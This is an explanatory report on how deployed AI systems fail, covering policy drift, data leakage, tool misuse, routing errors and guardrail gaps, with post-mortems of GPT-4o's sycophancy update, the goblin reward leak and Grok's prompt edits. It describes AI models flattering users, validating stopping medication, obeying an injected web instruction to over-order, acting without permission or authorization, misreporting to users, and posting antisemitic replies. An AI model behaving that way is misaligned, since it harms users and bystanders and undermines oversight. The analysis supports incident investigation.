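# How deployed AI systems come to produce harmful outputs: policy drift, context data leakage, tool misuse, routing errors and guardrail gaps

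## How a deployed AI system produces an answer, and five ways it fails

A deployed AI system is a language model together with the software that connects it to its users. The model continues the text it is given, using a very large set of numbers, called weights, that developers set during training. The surrounding software screens incoming messages, chooses which model will answer, collects the text the model needs, carries out actions and keeps records. When such a system gives someone dangerous advice or shows them a stranger's data, the cause may be the weights, but it is often the surrounding software or a change that someone made to it without intending harm.

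Five mechanisms recur in such failures: policy drift, context data leakage, tool misuse, routing errors and guardrail gaps. Most of them arise at an identifiable point between question and answer, so it helps to follow one request. An invented pharmacy chain has a chat assistant on its website that answers questions about medicines, looks up prescriptions and orders refills. A customer logs in and types, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets? And please refill them."

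### The path of one request

The message first goes through an input check, usually a *classifier*, which is a model that labels content, here as allowed or harmful. This check is one kind of *guardrail*, meaning any check around the model that blocks, changes or escalates an input, output or action. The pharmacy can move the classifier's threshold or switch off a category without changing the main model's weights. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software library, a configuration file determines which checks run, according to the company's *Guardrails Configuration*.

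A classifier with a stricter threshold misses less dangerous content but blocks more harmless requests. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, redeployed its Fable 5 model in 2026, it wrote that its classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, and that it therefore sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless. A pharmacy's AI system with this setting may refuse to tell a parent how much paracetamol is dangerous for a toddler.

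The *router* then decides which model or server handles the request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on conversation type, complexity, need for tools and the user's stated intent. Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions took over, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Safety checks can also redirect requests. By default, Anthropic switches a flagged message from Opus 5 to another model, though users can turn this off. These rules, limits and settings can all change without any change to the models.

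A *routing error* sends a request to the wrong model or server, or applies the wrong settings or safeguards to it. For example, the pharmacy's router might mistake a question about drug interactions for small talk and send it to a cheap model meant for questions about opening hours. That model produces a fluent answer, and the server reports a normal response. This is a *silent failure*, a fault that triggers no error and passes ordinary health checks while the content is wrong.

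The software then assembles the *context*, which is everything the model reads before it answers. For the pharmacy's customer, it contains the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation), the conversation so far, stored notes from earlier visits, passages from drug leaflets, descriptions of the available tools and any results those tools have returned. Staff can rewrite the system prompt in minutes or replace a leaflet, and the same weights may then give a different answer. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, that a second call with the same visible question does not repeat the first if the assembled context has changed.

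*Context data leakage* occurs when information in the context reaches someone who should not see it. For example, the pharmacy's memory store returns the record of another customer with the same surname, and the assistant lists that person's antidepressants. The context can also contain a *prompt injection*, which is text from an outside source, such as a web page, that the model wrongly treats as an instruction.

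The model uses the context to generate its answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some settings that affect this step are separate from the model's weights. The most important is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The weights change only when the developer installs a new version. After training a model on a broad range of text, developers put it through *post-training*, which shapes how it behaves. Post-training often uses a *reward signal*, a score that makes some responses more likely and others less likely. A badly chosen reward can change the model's behavior on many topics at once.

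Such a shift is one form of *policy drift*, in which the system's behaviour moves away from its intended rules without anyone deciding that it should. Editing the system prompt can also cause drift. The pharmacy's assistant has drifted if it starts agreeing with customers who want to double their dose after an update meant to make its tone warmer. One remedy is a *rollback*, a return to an earlier version.

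To order the refill the customer also wanted, the model writes a structured request with the name of an ordering function, a prescription number and a quantity. Ordinary software parses the request, runs the function and adds the result to the context. A model that works through a task in several steps and calls tools is an *agent*. The pharmacy controls which functions exist, what each may do and whether a person must approve a call, without retraining the model. *Tool misuse* occurs when the model does harm by calling an outside function wrongly, needlessly or without authority. For example, a customer asks only whether a refill is available, and the assistant orders one and charges the card.

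An output check may screen the answer before the customer sees it. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places for checks: the user's input, retrieved documents, the course of the dialogue, tool calls and the output. Checks on input and output are the most common, so the steps in between have fewer checks. A *guardrail gap* is a harmful case that no check covers, or that a check covers but misses. The pharmacy has such a gap if its output check looks for abusive language but not for a tablet strength ten times too high.

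Settings alone can create such a gap. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, customers can attach checks to an agent at four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the one on its underlying model. Giving the agent its own guardrail replaces the model's entirely, which can remove checks as well as add them. In Microsoft's example, if the agent's guardrail has no violence control for tool calls and tool responses, nothing scans them for violence, whatever the model's guardrail contains.

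Last, the system writes a log. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that it include the assembled context, the model's output, the parsed action, the tool call and its result, retries and guardrail decisions, because the final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs diverged. Anthropic's API for Fable 5 returns the same stop reason for a classifier's block and for the model's own refusal, and a second field names the classifier. An operator who stores only the stop reason cannot later tell the two apart. Keeping detailed logs conflicts with protecting privacy, acutely so for a pharmacy, whose logs hold medical conversations. Microsoft's security team warns that minimal logging, restricted retention and anonymised inputs narrow the record that investigators need.

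### Mechanism, trigger and harm

The five terms name mechanisms, or how a harm came about. An account of an incident also needs the trigger (the event that set it off) and the harm itself (who was hurt and how). In the case of the antidepressants, the mechanism is context data leakage through a memory store that matches records by surname. The trigger is an ordinary question from a customer who shares a surname with someone else on record. The harm falls on that other person, who took no part in the conversation and may never hear of it.

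The trigger, the mechanism and the harm vary independently. A traffic spike or a software release could set off a similar leak, so blocking one trigger may leave the mechanism in place. Different mechanisms can also cause the same harm. A customer who takes a double dose may have been advised by a model that had drifted, or by a cheap model that should never have received the question. Hydari and Iqbal similarly distinguish, for agents, between the source of a variation (a different token), its manifestation (a different tool call) and its consequence (a different refund decision).

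One incident can also involve several mechanisms. Suppose a supplier's web page contains a hidden line telling AI systems to order the largest pack. During a busy hour, the pharmacy's router sends refill requests to a small model that nobody approved for placing orders. That model treats the hidden line as an instruction and orders a year's supply. The pharmacy checks inputs and outputs but not tool calls. The injected line is the trigger, while the routing error, the tool misuse and the guardrail gap are each a *contributing cause*, a condition that helped produce the incident but may not have been enough by itself. Microsoft's security team says that an investigation may narrow the contributing factors without isolating one defect.

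Most lists of an incident's causes will include a guardrail gap, partly because a harmful output that reaches a customer has, by definition, passed every check on its way. "The guardrail failed" is therefore true of nearly every incident, but it explains few of them, because a gap causes harm only when something harmful reaches the point where the check should be. It is more useful to know what the guardrail failed to stop, and whether it could reasonably have been expected to.

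### What the five leave out

A sound model with the right leaflet in its context can still state the wrong maximum dose of a painkiller, because it tends to generate plausible text, which is sometimes false. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, classes such factual errors separately. Someone can also poison the training data long before a pharmacy deploys the model, planting text that teaches it a harmful habit. A person can also misuse a system that works as designed, for instance by asking ordinary questions about sedatives and using the answers to drug somebody.

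Under a strict reading of the definition, all of these cases are guardrail gaps, because no check stopped them. The term is useful only where a check was feasible, as it would be if the pharmacy could have compared every stated dose with a database.

### Why the same question can get different answers

Investigators of ordinary software faults repeat the input and watch the fault recur. With a language model this often fails. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula known as softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

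$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal illustrate this with a toy customer-support agent that has four possible next tokens, each representing an action: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0).

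| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row, but the denial rate rises from about one run in a thousand to about one in thirteen. Each chosen token also becomes part of the context for the next one, so one unlikely draw can change the rest of the answer or turn one tool call into another.

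Even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token, the same request can produce different answers. This happens because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes to 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes to 0.1. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), engineers sent a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 completions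 were identical. The new arithmetic was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 on a test workload with a smaller model.

Rounding changes which token the model chooses only when two tokens are almost equally likely. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it ran a text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, all of them among the 4.3% with the narrowest gap between the two leading candidates. But an answer contains many tokens, and in their test on mathematics problems 53.8% of answers differed somewhere before they applied their remedy. Consistent with this, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that numerical variation hardly affects tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and matters most between 0.2 and 0.8. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of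 Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, propose computing in 32-bit numbers to reduce this variation, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed choices at that precision.

This matters to a safety investigator because it can affect whether a model refuses a request, not just how it words the answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four open models 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random draws). Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got different verdicts across the combinations, for example a refusal in one and a full answer in another. Even at temperature zero, 5 to 12% did. These figures need some discounting because another language model assigned the verdicts, and part of the variation comes from its own inconsistency. Requests involving copyright, where the right response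 is debatable, were by far the least stable. The tested models are also small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to a leading commercial system.

A single replay is therefore weak evidence. If the pharmacy's assistant gives the double-dose advice in one conversation out of 100, one replay will come out clean 99 times in 100. Staff would need about 300 independent clean replays in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1% ($0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$). Much lower rates still matter at scale. With 20,000 conversations a day, a fault in one of every 5,000 means four cases daily. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticizes earlier research for describing instability without converting it into expected incidents at realistic volumes.

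A replay also does not always run on the same system. The leaflet may have changed, the order database almost certainly has, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may put a new version behind an unchanged model name. If a replay produces no harmful output, the system may have been repaired, the model may be different, or the result may be due to chance. A harmful replay is more informative because it proves that the output is possible under current conditions, though the original may have had a different cause. Investigators may not need a replay when chance plays little part in the failure. For example, if the log shows a stranger's record in the assembled context, that is enough to identify a fault in the memory store, whatever the model then generated.

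### Where the evidence comes from

The evidence on these mechanisms comes from people with very different access to the systems. Developers write *post-mortems*, accounts after an incident of what happened, why, and what will change. These give the best view of policy drift and routing errors, because the evidence is in training records and server settings that outsiders rarely see, but the developer chooses what to disclose. Security researchers show how data can leave the context, often by demonstrating an attack that nobody is known to have used. Incident investigators can reconstruct tool misuse call by call if the logs survive. Courts and regulators are good at establishing who was hurt and which safeguards a company had, but tend to examine how the system failed in less technical detail. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, though under artificial conditions. Incident databases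 and production monitoring give some idea of how often failures happen, but are skewed towards what people notice and report. The working methods of incident responders show how well anyone can tell the mechanisms apart when an investigation starts from one bad answer.

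## Developers' post-mortems: training updates that changed behaviour

Policy drift can begin in post-training, when a developer changes the rewards and the model's behaviour moves further than anyone planned. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has written two detailed post-mortems of such changes. The first concerns a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and the second a run of models that kept bringing up goblins. (Drift can also enter through edited instructions or settings, which leave different traces.)

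### How adding a signal can reverse a preference

The relevant stage of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt and writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the weights so that highly rated answers become more likely. Several reward signals usually feed the rating. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives examples: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. In the simplest scheme, the total reward for an answer $y$ is a weighted sum:

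$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k \, r_k(y)$$

Here $r_k(y)$ is the answer's score on signal $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of the total that this signal receives.

Suppose the pharmacy from the earlier example trains its own model. A customer writes, "I feel fine, so I've stopped my blood pressure tablets. Good call, right?" A candid answer warns that high blood pressure often causes no symptoms and suggests calling the doctor. A flattering answer congratulates the customer on listening to their body. The pharmacy's original signal, which measures quality, gives the candid answer 0.9 and the flattering one 0.5. The pharmacy then considers two new signals. One predicts whether the customer will press thumbs-up, and the other scores how well the tone matches answers the customer liked before. Both give the candid answer 0.3 and the flattering one 0.9. (All of these numbers are invented.)

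| Make-up of the reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 75% quality, 25% thumbs | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 75% quality, 25% tone match | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 50% quality, 25% thumbs, 25% tone match | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Each new signal looks safe by itself. With either one at a quarter of the total, the candid answer still wins by 0.15. With both, it loses by 0.10, although its quality score never changed. The tipping point depends on two gaps: the candid answer's lead on quality ($d_q = 0.4$) and the flattering answer's lead on the two approval signals ($d_a = 0.6$). The flattering answer wins once the combined share of the approval signals exceeds

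$$\frac{d_q}{d_q + d_a} = \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.6} = 0.4$$

A model rewarded for agreeing with customers about blood pressure tablets may start agreeing with them on other subjects too.

Rewarding user approval is risky because users rate an answer right after reading it, usually before they know whether the advice was good, and because they tend to like agreement. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of how 11 models respond to personal dilemmas. The models sided with the person asking 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

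### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For such updates, engineers often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate the result. The April 2025 update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

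OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared test questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time in conversation with each new model, were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). OpenAI launched the model despite these concerns because the evaluation and A/B test results were good.

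The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions in ways the company had not intended. The news site Infobae cites a Reddit user who wrote that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking a medication. Because ChatGPT's answers vary so much from run to run, a single post cannot show that the previous version would have answered differently. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a small rise in the rate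 of such answers could have affected many people.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A longer post-mortem, published days later on 2 May, describes several contributing causes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

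OpenAI called this an "early assessment", and the caution is appropriate. A rollback removes every change at once, so an improvement afterwards points to the update as a whole but doesn't show which change caused the problem. To find out, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and the post-mortem reports no such runs.

### Why the launch checks passed it

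OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and the company had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the launch process did not yet include that work.

The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. They also included high-stakes questions about suicide or health, but a model can answer those questions acceptably and still praise a rash decision that a user mentions in passing.

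A more basic weakness of the A/B test was that it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, because it used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI treated the result as evidence against its testers' doubts, but it was not independent of the reward signal.

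This incident closely fits the definition of policy drift, because the model's behaviour moved away from a written OpenAI rule and, by the company's account, nobody had decided that it should. The company did decide to launch despite the doubts, which was arguably the more avoidable mistake. A guardrail on individual messages would have been a poor substitute for a launch test, because a flattering answer often contains nothing that a content classifier is designed to detect. The problem becomes visible when someone compares many answers, or compares one answer with what a candid adviser would have said.

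OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to consider an opt-in trial phase before some launches, and to describe known limitations even for small updates. Later releases give some evidence that its practice changed. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update that OpenAI prepared with more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's own measurement, the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%.

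In September 2026 OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it did not always report truthfully to users and sometimes acted without their permission, according to am730's *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布*. OpenAI had made the opposite choice in a somewhat similar situation in April 2025. The comparison is loose because the 2026 warning came from formal tests, so the 2026 decision does not show what OpenAI would do if its tests looked good and only its testers objected.

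### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) deals with a much less serious symptom but traces the drift in more detail. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. While OpenAI was checking for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to have them included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find the increases alarming and did not investigate them further at that point.

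With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more frequent, and a second analysis linked them to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt asked for a playful, wise and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response. The remaining third of the mentions appeared in conversations where nobody had chosen that personality.

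OpenAI then audited the rewards by comparing how each reward signal had scored outputs for the same training tasks with and without mentions of goblins or gremlins. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out for giving higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, which happened to appear in text that the signal scored as suitably playful.

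That explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but not the remaining third. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To see whether the habit was spreading beyond it, OpenAI tracked goblin and gremlin mentions during training with and without the prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it. This is plausible because the reward changes weights that the model uses in every conversation, and nothing in the training procedure guarantees that the effect stays limited to conversations with the Nerdy prompt.

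The habit also spread through training data. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples directly. If a rewarded style makes goblins more common in the outputs, and some of those outputs become examples, the model learns again to mention goblins, this time as part of ordinary good writing. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were overused, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

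OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never launched with it, but GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This shows that a developer can withdraw the feature that started a habit and still ship the habit in the next model. It does not fully establish that the habit spread through training data, because GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and the account leaves open whether the faulty reward also acted on GPT-5.5 directly.

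OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered text with creature words out of its training data. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, it also added an instruction to suppress mentions of goblins. Like the prompt change of April 2025, this instruction limits a habit without removing it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users delete the instruction and bring the mentions back.

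The goblin metaphors were harmless, and they were unusually easy to investigate because a computer can count the word. A harmful habit could be harder to find. If the pharmacy offered an optional "cheerful" personality and trained it with a reward for upbeat answers, the model might learn to play down side effects, since upbeat answers about them tend to be reassuring. It might then carry this habit into its default voice and pass it to its successor through answers reused in training. Counting a single word would not reveal the habit, and many of the reassuring answers would be correct. OpenAI's measurements support the idea that a trait can spread this way, but they cannot show how readily a harmful one would, which fine-tuning experiments test more directly.

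Detection was slow even in the goblin case. OpenAI notes that no evaluation score fell sharply and no training metric spiked in a way that pointed to a particular change. It made the first count only because one researcher had noticed something odd, and it published its explanation around five months later.

### GPT-6 Luna: a side effect disclosed at release

Some unwelcome changes after an update are not drift. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI said in its release notes that it aimed for more concise answers and less excessive flattery. The update reached Free, Go and logged-out users. Plus and Pro subscribers would get it only as the fallback model after using up their GPT-6 messages.

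The same day, OpenAI published an addendum to Luna's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. According to Infobae, the addendum shows that the new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six metrics that OpenAI measured, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. Scores on health questions fell as well:

| OpenAI's test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
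|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (adjusted for length) | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The average answer shrank by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters. This may explain part of the fall in the health scores. For MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 synthetic conversations, specialists wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points each, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. A brief answer can lose points by leaving out a useful question or a suggestion to seek help, even if everything in it is true. The shorter length does not obviously explain the factual errors, since a shorter answer contains fewer statements that could be wrong.

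The 3.05-point drop on MentalHealthBench is probably more than chance, though the evidence is not strong. Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version. If the old version's was similar and the two errors were independent, the drop is about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference. The drop of 0.8 on HealthBench Professional is much weaker evidence of a real change.

The averages also don't show which patients a change would affect. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), a paper in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench. Only 4.5% of them, or about 15 conversations, involved a suicidal crisis, and 0.9%, or three, involved psychosis. A model could therefore become much worse at answering people with psychosis while its overall score hardly changed.

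It is also unclear how typical the factual errors are. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests these models' factual accuracy on real conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. The system card for the earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also has a section on user-flagged cases. If the six metrics come from such conversations, they can rank two versions but probably overstate how often either one errs in ordinary use.

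OpenAI presumably did not want the extra errors, but it had measured them, published the result and released the model anyway. That was a trade-off, and critics can argue about whether it was a good one. OpenAI made no such decision about sycophancy in the April 2025 GPT-4o update, because it had not measured it.

Someone who receives a wrong dose cannot tell the two apart. An investigator can do so only by finding out which version answered and what its developer knew at the time. A log that records only "GPT-6 Luna" would not show which version answered, because both October versions have that name. OpenAI's previous generation also had different versions under the same names. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month of release, because ChatGPT had moved to the August models while Codex still used the July ones.

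OpenAI also disclosed less about the update's intended benefit, reduced flattery, than about its factual error rates. It showed the error rates only in a chart, without figures in the text. Infobae cites the technology site Mixed, which pointed out that the release note has no example conversations or comparative results on flattery. Readers can therefore see one drawback of the update but not how much it reduced flattery, so they cannot judge whether the change was worthwhile.

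The intended rules can change too. Tom's Guide reports that in October 2026 OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec and dropped most of its detailed instructions on style, so that tone should now adapt to each person's preferences. That may suit users better, but it makes drift in tone harder to establish. If a user seems to enjoy praise, it is less clear when praising them departs from the rules.

### How far a developer's own account can be trusted

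A developer's post-mortem can establish a sequence of internal events that nobody else could reconstruct. In April 2025 anyone could see that ChatGPT had become flattering, but outsiders could not see that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that testers had felt uneasy, or that someone had weighed their unease against the A/B results. OpenAI's admission that it overruled the testers' warning is fairly credible because it makes the company look worse. The dates in a post-mortem also let outsiders compare a change in behaviour with the release that preceded it.

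Users also noticed the goblins, and they can read the instruction that suppresses them because Codex keeps a copy on their machines. But nobody outside the company can check the 76.2% figure or repeat the training run with a different reward.

The lack of confirmation matters most where a company has an interest in the answer. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 as an accident. Tom's Guide reports that Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, filed a lawsuit on 14 October 2026 accusing the company of hiding features that make ChatGPT extremely agreeable in order to keep people using it. If she is right, some of the agreeableness was a commercial choice rather than drift. OpenAI's post-mortem cannot settle this because the company is defending itself against the lawsuit.

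Published figures can also change after release. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate (how often it states falsehoods) had changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours. The reported rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had changed from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra's rate went from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate for the available model. On 22 September, OpenAI also revised Astra's HealthBench values because it had misconfigured the evaluation. These revisions are a reason for caution about differences of one or two points, including some of those for Luna.

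The largest limitation of post-mortems is that some incidents never get one. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later conceded that its release notes contained too little information. If the flattery had been milder, users might never have learned that anything had changed. Companies also decide when to disclose incidents. According to am730, OpenAI's AI agents entered Australian government websites without authorization, and the company later acknowledged that it should have told the authorities before finishing its investigation.

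The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often training updates go wrong. They over-represent changes that many users noticed or that were amusing enough to write about. If an update made a model slightly too reassuring about drug side effects, few users would notice, and the developer might not find out.

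## Developers' post-mortems: changed instructions and settings

A system can also drift while its weights stay the same. At the pharmacy, someone could edit the system prompt to ask for shorter answers, and the assistant might start leaving out warnings about drug interactions. A software release could bring back last year's instructions to recommend the chain's own painkillers. An engineer could lower the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. A fault could drop the part of the conversation in which the customer mentioned her kidney disease. Versions of all four happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026.

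### Why these edits get less scrutiny than a new model

A new model comes with a training run, a name and usually a system card, so its developer has an obvious point at which to test it. Editing a few words of a prompt creates no such point, and changing defaults or caching looks even less like a change to behaviour because engineers usually do it to save time or money.

*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects and found that developers had documented only 21.9% of them in the message that accompanies a code change. Some of those messages read only "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts". Even if someone reviewed an undocumented edit, a person who later searches the project's history for the cause of a bad answer may not find it. The data end in August 2024 and come from public projects, so large AI companies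 may do better.

Testing practice seems to lag too. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on regression testing (rerunning old tests after a change to see what broke), recommends testing after changes to prompts, generation settings, surrounding code or external tools, as well as to the model itself. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) studies agents whose prompts consist of separate modules, and reports that none of the systems it covers reruns tests on existing modules when someone adds a new one.

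### Grok in February and May 2025

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies publicly when people tag @grok in a post on X, Elon Musk's social network. In February 2025 users asked it who spread the most misinformation and found that its system prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instruction, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*.

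Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed the instruction. He said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reverted it once users pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). By his account, the change counts as policy drift only in the sense that one employee decided on it rather than the company.

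In the second, more conspicuous episode, on 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. One user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got an answer that didn't mention baseball, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company conceded in its statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that this person had bypassed its existing review process for prompt changes.

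xAI published neither the person's name nor the text of the edit. Grok itself told users that its prompt instructed it to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to include it even in unrelated answers. That would explain the baseball reply, but *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* cautions that language models often make things up and that Grok is not a reliable source on its own prompt. The February instruction also came out through Grok, but there an xAI executive confirmed it. Without that confirmation, investigators need the stored prompt. The company also blamed the unauthorised change for a reply that same week in which Grok doubted the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. That link is harder to judge, because an instruction about South Africa does not obviously produce it.

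### The July update and xAI's explanation

The third episode began with deliberate changes by xAI. On 4 July 2025 Musk announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly". Over the holiday weekend xAI changed its published instructions, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the second instruction applied only to well-supported claims.

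On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames, named Adolf Hitler as the historical figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate", and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI suspended Grok's replies that day and apologised at the end of the week.

In the apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, the team blames a separate change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds the @grok bot brought back old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. They stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day.

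To find the harmful instructions, xAI ran *ablations*, tests in which engineers remove part of a system and see whether its behaviour changes. The company named three instructions. The first told Grok to speak bluntly and not fear offending people who are politically correct. The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

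The second line tells Grok to reflect the tone of a user's post, so an extremist post becomes a guide to how the reply should sound instead of material to answer, dispute or refuse to engage with. Each reply then becomes context for the next, so Grok's replies can become much more extreme within a few exchanges. xAI said that the lines made Grok reinforce any leanings users had already introduced, including hate speech in the same thread, and that Grok sometimes overrode its core values in order to be engaging.

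### Did Grok only echo its users?

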